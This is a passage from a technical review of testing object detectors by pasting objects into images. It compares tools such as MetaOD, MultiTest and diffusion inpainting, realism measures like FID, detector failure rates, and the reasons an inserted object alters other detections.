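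The gain is smaller than MetaOD's, although the two experiments differ in almost every other way. MultiTest's random baseline already places every car on the road, and its cars may partly hide other cars. MultiTest's search also takes more computation, because each attempt requires another run of the detector. MetaOD needs only the boxes from the original image to find a position near an existing object.

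Free space runs out quickly in either case. In a separate trial of the camera-only system with 50 scenes, MultiTest produced a successful test with one inserted car in 88% of the scenes, three cars in 56% and six in 26%. The average number of attempts rose from 1.5 to 37. Gao and colleagues found busy city roads the hardest.

### Keeping the object on the ground

Gao and colleagues object that MetaOD has no physical constraints, so an inserted car may hang in the air or have the wrong perspective. This can happen because a single photograph doesn't record how far away anything is. Wang and Su had already answered in 2019 that MetaOD does not score the inserted object.

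The answer deals with only part of the objection. The floating car's pixels still influence the scores of nearby objects, and the detector has probably never seen such a scene in training. A violation then shows that the detector can stop detecting a parked car in a picture no camera would take. A person would still easily see the parked car, so the result is not meaningless, but a developer with a long list of errors may reasonably give it low priority.

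Other tools try to avoid the impossible scenes in the first place. The geometry is simple if the ground is flat and the camera level. Take an object of real height *H*, photographed from a camera at height *h* above the ground. If its base is *y* pixels below the horizon, then

height in the image = (*H* / *h*) × *y*

If the camera is 1.5 metres above the road, a 2-metre-tall van whose wheels are 90 pixels below the horizon should be 120 pixels high. If its wheels are 45 pixels below the horizon, it should be 60 pixels high. The program can find the horizon from the vanishing point, where the edges of a straight, level road appear to meet.

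*Testing Object Detection for Autonomous Driving Systems via 3D Reconstruction*, a 2021 entry in the ICSE conference's student research competition, applies this idea. The method estimates the vanishing point, builds 3D models of vehicles from real photographs, and adds them to blank spaces in a driving scene. The program can turn a 3D model to suit the road, which is impossible with a flat cut-out. The planned test set is 500 photographs from the Apollo driving dataset.

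Woodlief, Elbaum and Sullivan (2022), in *Semantic Image Fuzzing of AI Perception Systems*, kept the flat cut-outs but restricted where they could go. They used Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs in which annotators have labelled every pixel by category. To add a car, their program copies an unobstructed one from another photograph and pastes it at the same pixel coordinates. If the two photographs come from similar cameras and have the same vanishing point, the car will be the right size for its position.

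The program accepts the combination if it passes three checks:

- The vanishing points of the two photographs are in the same quarter of the image.
- The lower left corner of the car's box is on the road.
- The median brightness of the car is within 5 units, about 2% of the scale, of the area it will cover.

The brightness check would reject the dusk van that MetaOD's hash accepts. The vanishing-point check is much coarser. Cityscapes images are 1,024 pixels high, so two vanishing points in the same quarter can be hundreds of pixels apart. Suppose a car's wheels are at row 700 in both images, but the horizon is at row 400 in the car's original photograph and row 300 in the new one. The wheels are then 400 pixels below the horizon instead of 300, so the car should be a third larger. Woodlief and colleagues show a car that is visibly too small for this reason. They accepted the coarse check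 because exact matches between vanishing points are extremely rare.

Their other bad examples include a car with bright reflections under a cloudy sky and a car without a shadow. The program never adds shadows, since that would require the position of the sun and the shape of the surroundings. It also allows the new car to cover existing objects, and in one image the car is pasted over a person walking a dog. A strict rule against overlap would prevent this, but it would also exclude many ordinary street scenes in which one car partly hides another.

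Woodlief and colleagues generated 50,000 images with an added car, 50,000 with an added person and 50,000 in which a car had changed colour. They ran all of them through five segmentation systems, which label pixels instead of drawing boxes, so the results provide little evidence about the insertion relation for detectors. The placement rules could be used for either task, but they need labelled pixels to find the road and cut out objects cleanly. Someone with unlabelled photographs would need a segmentation model to label the pixels and would have to accept its mistakes.

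MultiTest gets the missing depth from the lidar scan. A segmentation network finds the points that belong to the road, and the program builds a surface from them. It samples positions and headings on this surface and rejects any position where the new car's box would contain points from something else. Gao and colleagues selected 1,674 ordinary vehicles to insert from ShapeNet, a library of three-dimensional models. MultiTest has the most thorough placement method, but it needs a lidar scan for every photograph and has only been used for cars, so a tester with pictures from a shop or a kitchen can't apply it directly.

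### Generating the object instead of pasting it

Since about 2022, image generators have offered another way to add an object. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in small steps until a picture remains. For inpainting, the user marks a region, and the model fills it to match the surroundings and a description or reference picture. Inside that region, the model can paint the reflections, soft edges and shadow that a pasted cut-out lacks.

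Buburuzan, Sharma and colleagues (2025) use this technique in *MObI* for driving scenes with camera and lidar data. The user supplies one picture of the object and a three-dimensional box that sets its position, size and heading. They point out that without the box, the generator can place an object in several plausible ways, which leaves the tester little control. In their experiments, they put the box where a real car or pedestrian already was, to avoid errors such as a car on the pavement.

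That choice turns the insertion into a replacement, so the expected output is the original list without the old object and with the new one, combining the insertion and deletion relations. The same is true of the images by Yang and colleagues and of those in *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* by Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), who replaced objects on the road with animals, household items and odd hybrids. *Semantic Robustness Probing via Inpainting*, by Steckhan, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), leaves the choice to the tester. Users of its tool, SemProbes, upload photographs from the place where the detector will work, mark a region by hand or automatically, and describe what should appear there. The tool then runs the detector and shows its output before and after the edit. If users mark an empty piece of floor, the edit is a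 true insertion.

#### Pixels outside the marked region

The insertion relation assumes that nothing changes except the area under the new object. Pasting a cut-out guarantees this, but a diffusion editor doesn't. In many of these models, including Stable Diffusion and *MObI*, an encoder first compresses the picture into a much smaller grid of numbers, the diffusion steps modify this grid, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels. In *MObI*, a square of 512 × 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 × 64, so each cell represents 64 pixels. The decoder can't restore every detail, so objects outside the edited area, such as a distant pedestrian, may also change slightly.

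If the detector then misses the pedestrian, the tester can't tell whether the new object or the altered pedestrian caused the miss. Small lettering, faces and distant objects are the most likely to be altered, and distant objects are often ones the detector barely found in the original image.

The remedy is to copy the original pixels back:

composite image = *M* × edited image + (1 − *M*) × original image

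*M* is 1 inside the region that was meant to change and 0 everywhere else. Buburuzan and colleagues do roughly this when they take only the object's box from the generated picture, insert it into the original photograph and smooth the border. The smoothing gives *M* values between 0 and 1 along the edge, so the tester should leave a small gap between this border and the nearest existing object.

Mütze and colleagues cut a square out of the photograph, edited it with the generator and pasted the whole square back. They chose this because it was faster than editing the full image and gave smoother results. Everything outside the square is original, but the generator may have changed pixels inside the square that lie outside the marked region. This hardly matters for testing whether detectors detect the new object, as they did, but it would matter for the insertion relation if another object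 were partly inside the square.

More seriously, Mütze and colleagues report that in some images the generator produced no object, made only slight changes to the background, or removed an object that was already there. A detector is right not to report a removed object, but an automatic comparison would count this as a missed detection. The researchers checked the images by hand and reduced one set from 3,580 to 3,539.

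Yang and colleagues automated most of this check with the detector YOLOv8x. If it doesn't find the intended object in the marked region, the program generates the image again, up to a total of three attempts. In a trial on 1,000 images that people had labelled, 94% of the objects YOLOv8x accepted were good, but it accepted only 68% of the good ones. The final collection is therefore skewed towards objects that YOLOv8x detects easily. The check also covers only the marked region, so it wouldn't detect damage to a neighbouring object.

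A tester can check the rest of the photograph without any model by subtracting the original image from the composite. The difference should be zero at every pixel outside the permitted region. This works only if the files are lossless, because saving a photograph again as a JPEG changes pixels throughout the picture, including any pasted cut-outs. The original and the composite should therefore go to the detector in the same lossless format.

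Copying the original pixels back makes the image less realistic if *M* follows the object's outline closely, because it erases the shadow on the ground beside the object. Extending *M* to include the shadow enlarges the permitted region, which leaves fewer positions where the region touches no existing object.

*Reference-Guided Diffusion Inpainting For Multimodal Counterfactual Generation* (2025), a longer account of the *MObI* method, includes a test close to insertion. Each of 372 objects was replaced by a generated version based on a picture of the same object from another moment. The detector, BEVFusion, usually found the new version, and in the example shown, the boxes of the other objects barely changed. This is encouraging for the editing method, but it is a mild test of the detector because the new object looks like the old one and stands in the same place.

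### Measuring realism

Wang and Su tried to show that their composites look natural by comparing histograms of gradients. A gradient describes how strongly, and in which direction, the brightness changes at a pixel. The histogram counts how often each direction occurs, which roughly summarizes the edges in an image. The histograms of the original and composite images overlapped by 98 to 99%.

Almost any insertion would achieve this figure. Suppose the new object covers a share *a* of the image and every pixel has the same weight in the histogram. The original and edited images share the remaining 1 − *a*, apart from a thin line around the object, so their histograms must overlap by at least about 1 − *a*, whatever the object looks like. An object of 80 × 80 pixels covers 2.1% of a 640 × 480 photograph, which guarantees an overlap of nearly 98%, whether the object is a car on the road or a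 car in the sky. If the histogram gives more weight to strong edges, the exact limit changes, but most of the overlap still comes from pixels that the two images share.

#### Fréchet Inception Distance

A more common measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two collections of images instead of two single ones. A standard image classifier, Inception-v3, turns every image into a list of features. For the real images, the program calculates the mean *μ*ᵣ and the covariance Σᵣ of these features, which describes how they vary together. It does the same for the generated images, *μ*₉ and Σ₉, and combines them:

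FID = ‖*μ*ᵣ − *μ*₉‖² + Tr( Σᵣ + Σ₉ − 2(ΣᵣΣ₉)^½ )

Tr is the trace, the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. If the real images have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and the generated images have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 3, the FID is 1 + 1 = 2. A lower FID means the two collections are more alike.

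Gao and colleagues used 200 driving scenes to compare several ways of inserting cars:

| Method | FID |
|---|---|
| cars copied from other photographs, random position | 106.13 |
| cars copied from other photographs, positioned on the road | 107.62 |
| rendered cars, random position | 91.34 |
| rendered cars, positioned on the road (MultiTest) | 86.89 |
| MetaOD, with a separate tool for the lidar data | 65.57 |
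| MultiTest with only one car per image | 62.53 |

MetaOD scores better than MultiTest, but Gao and colleagues attribute this to the number of cars, since MetaOD inserts one and MultiTest up to three. The last row supports this explanation, as the two tools score nearly the same when each inserts one car. The measure therefore has a weakness, because it gives smaller edits better scores and would rate a tool that inserted nothing very highly.

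In the first two rows, moving the copied cars from random positions to valid ones on the road made the FID slightly worse. For rendered cars, a valid position improved it by less than five points. FID evidently responds more to how the car's pixels look than to whether a car could be there, so it can't settle the objection about cars in the air. Differences of a few points also mean little here, because the standard version of FID uses 2,048 features, and 200 images are too few to estimate how so many features vary together. *ObjTest* also uses FID to check naturalness, with the same limitations.

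Buburuzan and colleagues avoid part of the problem by calculating FID only for the area around the new object, so the unchanged background has less influence. They also use CLIP-I, which measures how closely the new object resembles the reference picture, and LPIPS, which compares the generated patch with the real one at several levels of a neural network. They can use LPIPS because a real object stood in the same place. A tester who inserts an object on empty ground has no real patch for comparison and can use only FID and CLIP-I.

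#### Asking people, or a model that imitates them

Gao and colleagues also asked 16 people to rank the results of the methods in the first four rows of the table for each of 20 scenes. All 16 had at least a master's degree in computer science or software engineering, and seven had worked on autonomous driving for more than two years. They preferred MultiTest for the naturalness of the camera image, and its lead over the next method was statistically significant.

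MetaOD was not among the four methods compared. The closest to it pasted copied cars at random positions, without selecting them by hash or adjusting their size as MetaOD does. The ranking therefore suggests that rendered cars placed on the road look more natural than crudely pasted ones, but it doesn't show how much more natural MultiTest's images look than MetaOD's. The participants also didn't compare the images with real photographs, so even the top-ranked images may have looked artificial.

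Judging tens of thousands of images by hand takes a lot of work, so Woodlief and colleagues tried using a classifier instead. They trained it on more than 48,000 images from Cityscapes and from their own program. It could distinguish edited photographs from unedited ones but not plausible edits from implausible ones, because the training data put both kinds of edit in the same group. Sorting the 24,000 edited images by hand would have solved this, but it was too much work.

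Yang and colleagues come closer to what a tester needs by using three vision-language models to check whether a new object's location makes sense, whether its size suits the scene and whether it could appear with the other objects. The prompt excludes image quality from the check, so a badly blended car can pass if it is on the road. People agreed with the models' verdict in 95.1% of a sample of 1,000 images, but the sample included only images on which all three models agreed. The models disagreed on about a quarter of the collection, and a tester would probably most want a second opinion on those images.

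## What the tests found in commercial and open-source detectors

In 2019, Wang and Su tested four commercial services, from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM, and four free models that come with TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software. The detectors failed on 38,345 of 292,206 composite images, or 13.1%. Amazon's service had the highest published failure rate, and RCNN Resnet, one of the TensorFlow models, had the lowest.

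| Detector | Published failure rate | Without relocated images (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| all eight | 38,345 of 292,206 (13.1%) | 28,959 of 282,820 (10.2%) |
| Amazon | 15.6% | 4,621 of 37,500 (12.3%) |
| RCNN Resnet | 10.5% | below 10.5% |

The right-hand column is calculated from Wang and Su's tables. Each detector's image count is ten times the number of objects it detected in the original images, plus the number of relocated images. The relocated images all show failures because Wang and Su counted only those that did. Excluding relocated images, about one insertion in ten produced a violation.

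Relocated images make up 24.5% of all failures (9,386 of 38,345), not the 32.4% that Wang and Su state. Dividing 9,386 by the 28,959 other failures, instead of by the total, gives their figure. For Amazon, the published 15.6% implies about 1,450 relocated images among about 6,100 failures, or about 24%. Relocation therefore inflated Amazon's rate about as much as the overall rate.

The experiment cost about $538 and took 613 hours, or roughly 1.4 cents and one minute per failing image. A person checking labelled photographs could hardly find errors that cheaply. But the low cost is useful only if the failures are real and distinct, and many of these images show the same photograph with the inserted object in a slightly different place.

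### The IBM "service" was a published model

Wang and Su count four of their eight detectors as commercial services, but their reference for IBM is to the MAX Object Detector, a free model that IBM published with its code. According to the model's documentation, reproduced on the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms, the program runs SSD MobileNet V1, a small single-stage detector, by default, and users can choose a Faster R-CNN model instead. Both models come from the TensorFlow collection, as do the four that Wang and Su tested under TensorFlow's name.

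The documentation is from 2023 or shortly before, so the program may have offered a different choice in 2019. IBM also ran a public trial copy on its own servers. Node-RED is a tool that builds programs from ready-made blocks, and one of its examples, *Localize and identify multiple objects in a single image*, used this copy from about the beginning of 2019. The example advises users to set up their own copy for anything beyond evaluation. IBM's entry was therefore closer to a demonstration than to a paid product.

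This leaves three closed commercial services and five models with a common origin. The IBM model could be the same network as one of the four TensorFlow models. Any difference between the two results would then come from the settings, such as the confidence threshold. IBM's program discards detections below 0.7 by default, while Rosenfeld and colleagues, who used models from the same collection, showed detections above 0.5. Raising the threshold reduces the number of objects detected by the same network and can change its failure rate.

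### Lost and invented objects

Wang and Su manually checked about 800 images, and the only errors they found were objects that the detectors lost or invented, which they call recognition failures. They found no badly drawn boxes or wrong labels.

If the 800 images were a random sample of the violations, an error type that appears in none of them very probably makes up less than 0.4% of all violations (3/800, a common rule of thumb). Such a low rate of label changes is surprising given the 2018 study, in which a chair in the living room became a "couch" and label changes explained nearly a quarter of the affected positions at τ = 0.5. But that quarter includes positions where the inserted object hides part of another object, and a partly hidden chair is easier to mistake for a couch. Rosenfeld and colleagues did not repeat the label comparison for positions where nothing is hidden. Another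 possible explanation is that Wang and Su recorded a changed label as one lost object and one invented object.

Neither study has separate totals for missed and spurious detections. MetaOD's totals are probably skewed towards missed detections, because its criterion doesn't flag some low-scoring spurious ones. MultiTest counts the two separately, but only for cars in driving scenes.

### Why the failure rates do not rank the detectors

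The published violation rates, highest for RCNN Resnet and lowest for Amazon, don't reliably rank the detectors, because violations are counted per image and detectors differ in how many objects they report in each image. Amazon's 37,500 composites correspond to 3,750 detected objects, or 7.5 for each of the 500 original images. RCNN Inception, a TensorFlow model like RCNN Resnet, detected 14.7 per image, so it had almost twice as many objects to lose each time MetaOD pasted something in.

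A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose that an insertion makes the detector lose each original object with the same probability *p*, independently of the others, and that spurious detections play no part. In an image with *n* detected objects, the probability of a violation is then

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For Amazon, a failure rate of 12.3% with 7.5 objects gives *p* = 1.7%. The next table applies this value to other numbers of objects.

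| Detected objects per image | Expected share of failing images |
|---|---|
| 5 | 8.4% |
| 7.5 (Amazon) | 12.3% |
| 14.7 (RCNN Inception) | 22.7% |

If RCNN Inception lost individual objects as often as Amazon's service, it would fail on 22.7% of the images. Amazon's actual failure rate was 15.6%, the highest of the eight detectors, so RCNN Inception's was no higher than that. This means RCNN Inception's per-object loss rate, *p*, was at most 1.2%, about two-thirds of Amazon's. Even if the two had equal failure rates in the published table, RCNN Inception would be considerably more reliable per object.

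The independence assumption is doubtful, though. An insertion that affects one parked car may well affect the car next to it, so losses probably come in groups. If an inserted object affected only its immediate neighbour, the number of other objects in the photograph wouldn't matter, and the ranking would be fairer than the model suggests. The truth is probably in between, because guided insertion produced more failures than random placement, but random placement still produced many.

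The model also uses the average number of objects per photograph, but MetaOD makes ten composites for every detected object, so crowded photographs contribute more images. For example, two photographs with 2 and 13 detected objects have an average of 7.5, the same as for Amazon. They yield 20 and 130 composites, so the average composite contains 11.5 original objects. A failure rate of 12.3% over these 150 images would imply a *p* of 1.1% instead of 1.7%. Correcting the estimates for Amazon and the other detectors would require the number of objects in every photograph.

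Uneven weighting also affects the overall rate. RCNN Inception's 14.7 objects per image correspond to about 73,500 composites, a quarter of the total for all eight detectors. This model therefore has about twice the weight in the combined 10.2% that it would have if every detector counted equally.

A detector that reports many objects is not necessarily accurate. COCO's photographs have about seven labelled objects each. If the 500 backgrounds were typical, RCNN Inception reported twice as many objects as the annotators had marked. Some of the extra boxes may show real objects that the annotators skipped, but others are probably false. The test treats them all alike, so a detector that stops reporting a false object after an insertion gets a violation. A detector that reports nothing has no failures, because MetaOD makes no composites for it.

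A fairer comparison would use the same photographs and insertion positions for every detector and count the objects each detector lost as a share of those it originally detected. The count could also be limited to objects that all the detectors had found. MetaOD's published percentages can't be converted into this measure because they count failing images, and a detector may have lost one or several objects in each.

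Even the uncertainty of a single rate is hard to estimate, because many composites share the same photograph. Amazon's 12.3% comes from 37,500 composites made from 500 photographs. If the composites were independent trials, the standard error would be 0.17 percentage points. At the other extreme, where all composites of a photograph pass or fail together, it would be about 1.5 points. The highest and lowest published rates differ by 5.1 points, so some of the order in the middle of the table could change with another 500 photographs.

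### What the 2018 study measured

Rosenfeld and colleagues tested only freely available models in their main experiments. They concentrated on the most accurate one in the TensorFlow collection, a version of Faster R-CNN with a reported score of 43 AP on COCO. In the living-room example, this model missed the elephant in at least five of the eleven pictures that showed it in different places. It also stopped detecting a cup in two of the pictures and a book in five.

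They then let a program pick both the photograph and the object at random. In one case, it picked a keyboard to paste into a photograph of hot dogs on a table. With the keyboard in one position, the detector reported a partly hidden hot dog as both a sandwich and a doughnut, and the visible part of a small sign as a book. With the keyboard in a second position, it reported a couch in the area under the table. In a third position, it reported one of the hot dogs as a teddy bear. With a bear pasted at different positions in another photograph, the detector reported a kite, a knife and a mobile phone. The weaker detectors made similar mistakes.

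Rosenfeld and colleagues chose these pictures using their ranking by newly reported classes, so the pictures show what can happen but not how often it happens. In several of them, the inserted object also hides part of something else.

Detectors made mistakes even when the pasted object added no new class to the scene, so unfamiliar combinations, such as a keyboard among hot dogs, don't fully explain the errors. Rosenfeld and colleagues showed this by copying objects to another place in the same photograph. Detectors labelled the foot of a copied cow a "remote" when it was near a television, and the lower part of a potted plant a handbag or a cup when a person's hand was nearby. MetaOD's results support the same conclusion on a larger scale, because it inserts only classes that the photograph already contains.

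#### Twenty-nine photographs

The five-pixel scan of 29 photographs gives a better idea of how common the effect is. At τ = 0.5, the insertion affected 20.6% of all positions, but only 4.5% of the positions where the inserted object covered no original detection.

The 4.5% average comes from a very large number of positions but only 29 photographs. Nearly every photograph could have a few sensitive spots, or one or two could be affected at almost every position, since a single photograph affected everywhere would add 3.4 percentage points to the average. The published table can't distinguish between these cases because it gives only averages. It also doesn't name the detector, so the result can't be attributed to the strong Faster R-CNN model or to any other.

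Excluding covered objects also changes the sample. A photograph of a crowded street has far fewer positions where a pasted object covers nothing than a photograph of a single boat. If the average pools all positions, the 4.5% comes mostly from sparse photographs, which have few objects for the detector to miss. This shift could explain some of the drop from 20.6%.

#### A commercial service that misread a sign

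Rosenfeld and colleagues also uploaded two pictures of a sign to Google's image-recognition service, each with a keyboard pasted in a different place, well away from the sign. The service read the sign's text as "dog bi" in one picture and "La Cop" in the other. The researchers call the experiment preliminary. It tested text reading rather than object detection, and two arbitrarily chosen pictures can't show how often the effect occurs. But it suggests that the effect can occur in a different kind of image recognition, and in a product whose inner workings the testers couldn't see.

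### Why 10.2% and 4.5% do not conflict

Both figures are for insertions that cover no existing detection, and MetaOD's rate is more than twice as high. But the experiments differ in nearly every choice that affects the rate.

| | MetaOD | 2018 study |
|---|---|---|
| original images | 500 | 29 |
| detectors | eight | not named for this result |
| inserted object | same class as an object in the photograph | random object from another photograph |
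| positions | close to an existing object | all positions on a grid |
| condition for passing | every original detection has a match | average overlap of at least τ |
| share failing, nothing covered | 10.2% | 4.5% at τ = 0.5 |

The choice of positions alone could explain much of the gap, because guided insertion is designed to find difficult places. MetaOD's own trial with random positions, which is closer to the 2018 design, still had a failure rate of 9.8%, about twice the 2018 rate. However, the two criteria also differ for crowded photographs, where each additional object gives MetaOD another chance to find a failure but reduces the effect of a single loss on the 2018 score.

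The order reverses at a stricter τ of 0.99, where the 2018 figure for uncovered objects is 22.4%. Neither study therefore confirms or contradicts the other's percentage. Both support the less precise conclusion that several detectors from 2018 and 2019 changed their output for untouched objects often enough for a tester to find many examples without labels.

### Results for newer detectors

The public project page for *ObjTest*, which would be the natural successor to these experiments, gives no failure rates for YOLOv5. The tool also compares the detector's output with updated labels instead of with the output for the original image, so a fall in accuracy could mean that the detector missed the pasted object, stopped detecting an existing one, or both. *ObjTest* compares object-level changes with random changes in brightness, contrast and blur across the whole image to find out whether they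 are harder for a detector than ordinary disturbances.

No published experiment has measured how often current YOLO or transformer detectors violate the insertion relation. But several studies have tested newer detectors on edited images, and some come close to measuring this.

#### Detectors that take a written description

An open-vocabulary detector looks for whatever the user describes in words rather than a fixed list of classes, such as COCO's 80. Mütze and colleagues tested four of these and an ordinary Faster R-CNN on street scenes in which an image generator had replaced one object on the road with an odd hybrid. They counted the new object as found if a box with a score above 0.1 overlapped it with an IoU above 0.5. The shares of missed objects below are calculated from their counts for 3,539 images.

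| Detector | Missed with "object" | Missed with "object on the street" |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 16% | 26% |
| OmDet | 25% | 26% |
| MDETR | 38% | 31% |
| YOLO-World | 89% | 49% |
| Faster R-CNN (no description) | 38% | – |

Adding three words to the description nearly halved YOLO-World's misses but increased Grounding DINO's by more than half. With the vaguer description "something on the street", Grounding DINO's miss rate was 54%. An insertion test of a detector that takes a text description therefore has to use the same description for the original and edited images, and its result applies only to the detector used with that description.

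These misses involve only the new object, so they would count as failures under MultiTest's stricter relation but not under MetaOD's. The detectors also missed real objects in the unedited photographs. Grounding DINO, for example, missed 14% of them when given the description "object", so an artificial look can't explain most of the 16% of new objects it missed.

At the low confidence threshold of 0.1, Grounding DINO also returned about ten other boxes per image. Mütze and colleagues count them as false because only one object in each image had a label, but many of them may show real things. In an insertion test, the detector would have to preserve all ten. A tester using this threshold would probably see many violations caused by low-confidence boxes appearing and disappearing.

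Mütze and colleagues also found that failures were concentrated in certain scenes. They used each photograph twenty times with different generated objects, and repeated this with four generator settings. The detectors missed almost every new object in some photographs and none in most. Where the object stood mattered more than what it was. If violations of the insertion relation are concentrated in the same way, adding more photographs will improve an estimated failure rate much more than adding more insertions to the same photographs.

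#### The same measurement with the blame reversed

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Multi-Object Insertion for Detection Data Augmentation*, came closest to testing an open-vocabulary detector by insertion, although this was not their aim. They built a system that adds a requested number of vehicles or other objects to drone and driving photographs. To check whether an image editor had left the existing objects alone, they ran Grounding DINO before and after the edit and matched the boxes. If an object no longer had a matching box, they counted it as "unpreserved" and attributed the missing box to the editor.

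MetaOD would make the same comparison but attribute any discrepancy to the detector. Either explanation can be right, depending on the image. Huang and colleagues had good reason to suspect the image editors, because these change pixels far from the new objects. Outside the edited regions, other methods' mean squared pixel error was roughly two to three and a half times that of their own system, a difference of 3.3 to 5.5 decibels.

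Copying back the original pixels outside the new objects would show which interpretation is right, because any remaining losses would be violations by Grounding DINO. The number of remaining losses would also be useful to anyone who grades image editors with a detector, since it shows how many objects would be counted as "damaged" even if the editor were perfect.

#### Current detectors on new backgrounds

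*ContextShift* (2026) tests five detectors, including YOLO26 and RF-DETR, with nearly the opposite edit. It keeps the object in a COCO photograph and replaces the natural background. Each photograph has a single object from one of 30 classes, which include vehicles, animals and furniture but not food or small accessories. The available labels make it possible to count missed and false detections separately.

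| Detector | Missed objects per image | False detections per image | All detections per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | +90% | −61% | −44% |
| RF-DETR-L | +184% | −53% | −43% |
| D-FINE-L | +152% | −33% | −31% |
| YOLO26M | +159% | −48% | −36% |
| Faster R-CNN | +227% | −42% | −35% |

All five detectors reported fewer objects. Their false detections fell, but the number of missed objects roughly doubled or tripled. The three current-generation models, YOLO26M, RF-DETR-L and D-FINE-L, lie between the two older ones.

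The percentages can't be used to rank these detectors either, because each is relative to how many objects the detector missed before. If one detector's misses rise from 4 to 13 in 100 images, that is a 225% increase. If another's rise from 20 to 38, that is a 90% increase, although it has twice as many additional misses. *ContextShift* also scores how well each detector's average precision holds up. YOLO26M scores highest at 0.93 and RF-DETR-L lowest at 0.78. Faster R-CNN, which has the largest relative increase in misses, is second at 0.89.

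Replacing a whole background is a much larger change than adding a dog to an empty road, so these figures can't serve as estimates for the insertion relation. They do suggest that recent detectors still depend heavily on what surrounds an object, so a new object nearby could plausibly affect detection too. How often this happens with YOLO26 or RF-DETR is still unknown.

### No repeat of the commercial test

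Nobody appears to have published a repeat of MetaOD's test on the commercial services. Amazon, Google and Microsoft still sell image recognition over the internet, but a provider can replace the model behind a service without renaming the service. The 2019 rates may therefore describe models that customers can no longer use, and they don't show whether Amazon's current service is better or worse than Google's.

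IBM's model is the exception because its code is public. According to Ecosyste.ms, IBM last changed it in May 2023, and the licence allows anyone to run it on their own computer. A tester could use it to check part of the 2019 experiment if they knew which of the two networks and which confidence threshold Wang and Su used. The result would be of historical interest, since few people would choose this model for a new product.

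Cost is unlikely to prevent a new test of commercial detectors, since the first one cost $538. Unlike a downloaded model, though, a commercial one could be updated by its provider during the test, which originally took 613 hours, or more than 25 days of continuous running. The tester should therefore send each original image and its composites close together, and send some originals again at the end. If the detections for an identical file have changed, a difference between an original and its composite may not be due to the inserted object.

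## Why a pasted object changes detections elsewhere in the image

Failure counts show that a pasted object can change the detections of objects it doesn't touch, but not why. Rosenfeld and colleagues proposed several mechanisms in 2018 but tested them only lightly. Later experiments, most of them on other tasks, provide some of the missing evidence.

### Features that cover a wide area

A convolutional layer calculates each number in its feature map from a small window of the layer below. The pixels that can influence a number are its receptive field. After one layer with a 3 × 3 window, the receptive field is 3 × 3 pixels. After three such layers, it is 7 × 7, an example given in *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021). Layers that shrink the map make the receptive field grow faster. *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* (Saha, Subramanya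 and colleagues, 2019) reports that the receptive fields of YOLOv2's final layer span the whole image, so any pixel could in principle affect any detection.

Most of these influences are weak. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) found that influence falls off from the centre roughly like a bell curve and is substantial in only a fraction of the receptive field. If the curve had a standard deviation of 50 pixels, a pixel 100 pixels from the centre would have about 14% of the central pixel's influence, and one 150 pixels away would have about 1%. Violations should therefore be most common near the inserted object.

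MetaOD's comparison of guided and random insertion fits this prediction. Guided insertion produced more failures for every detector, from 26% more for Google's service to 149% more for SSD Mobilenet. Wang and Su attribute this to a nearby object disturbing the regions or grid cells that the detector uses for recognition. They did not test this explanation, and the joint boxes described earlier are another possible cause.

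Saha and colleagues showed that distant pixels can also affect detections. They put a 100 × 100 pixel square in the top left corner of 416 × 416 images, using only images where it covered no object of the class under attack. An optimisation program adjusted the square's pixels until YOLOv2 stopped detecting that class. The mAP fell from 76.04 to 55.42, while a plain white square or one filled with random noise did not reduce it. *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (2019) describes a patch that makes YOLOv3 miss nearly every object in the image, even those far from the patch.

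Saha and colleagues also trained a version of YOLOv2 with a penalty for relying on features outside an object's box, and the attack did less damage. This supports their view that the patch works through the object's surroundings. The experiments show that a patch with optimised pixels can change detections elsewhere in the image, but they don't show what an ordinary pasted object, such as a dog, usually does.

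Shrinking the feature map may also explain why detections disappear and return as the inserted object moves by a few pixels. Suppose a layer keeps the first and third of every four values. It reduces the row 0, 0, 9, 0 to 0, 9. If the pattern moves one place to the right, the row becomes 0, 0, 0, 9 and the layer keeps only zeros. Rosenfeld and colleagues list this effect as a possible cause.

### Background inside the box

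Boxes are rectangular and most objects are not, so the box around a cat also contains part of the sofa it is sitting on. Faster R-CNN cuts a rectangle out of the feature map, divides it into cells and, in the usual version, keeps only the largest value in each cell. If the values in a cell are 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3, it keeps 0.4. If a pasted object raises the last value to 0.9, it keeps 0.9 instead, and the 0.4 from the cat is lost.

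A rule against overlapping boxes keeps the pasted object out of an existing object's bounding box, but features just inside the box's edge still depend on pixels just outside it. This dependence should therefore affect objects that fill little of their box, such as a bicycle or a person with outstretched arms, more than a bus.

Rosenfeld and colleagues call the mixing of an object's features with those of its surroundings feature interference. They demonstrated it with a partly visible cat that YOLOv3 labelled "zebra". They changed the pixels around the cat step by step and left the cat itself alone:

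| Pixels outside the box | Non-cat pixels inside the box | Label |
|---|---|---|
| original | original | zebra |
| blank | original | zebra |
| blank | blank | cat |
| random noise | blank | dog |

Blanking the background inside the box corrected the label, so that background had contributed to the mistake. In the last step, only the pixels outside the box changed, yet the label became "dog", which shows that pixels outside a box can change the label of the object in it.

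The probe used one cat, one detector, and random noise rather than a pasted object. It also provides little evidence about rectangular pooling, because YOLOv3 classifies this cat from the features of a single grid cell. Given these limits, Rosenfeld and colleagues call feature interference only "perhaps the root cause" of most of the effects they saw. They regard apparent effects of context and partial occlusion as special cases of it.

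Meivar and Avidan (2026), in *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free*, ran a much larger experiment of the same type on image search instead of detection. They took about 3,200 objects from COCO and, with each of ten networks, averaged the features inside each object's outline to get a descriptor. They then searched about 845,000 other objects for the closest descriptor and checked whether it belonged to the same class. When they replaced everything outside the outline with grey, the networks kept between 28% and 67% of their original accuracy, even though the object's pixels and the averaged area were the same.

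On average, the networks kept 20% of their accuracy on the smallest third of objects and 80% on the largest third. If detectors behave the same way, an insertion test should find more missed small objects, such as cups, than missed large ones, such as buses.

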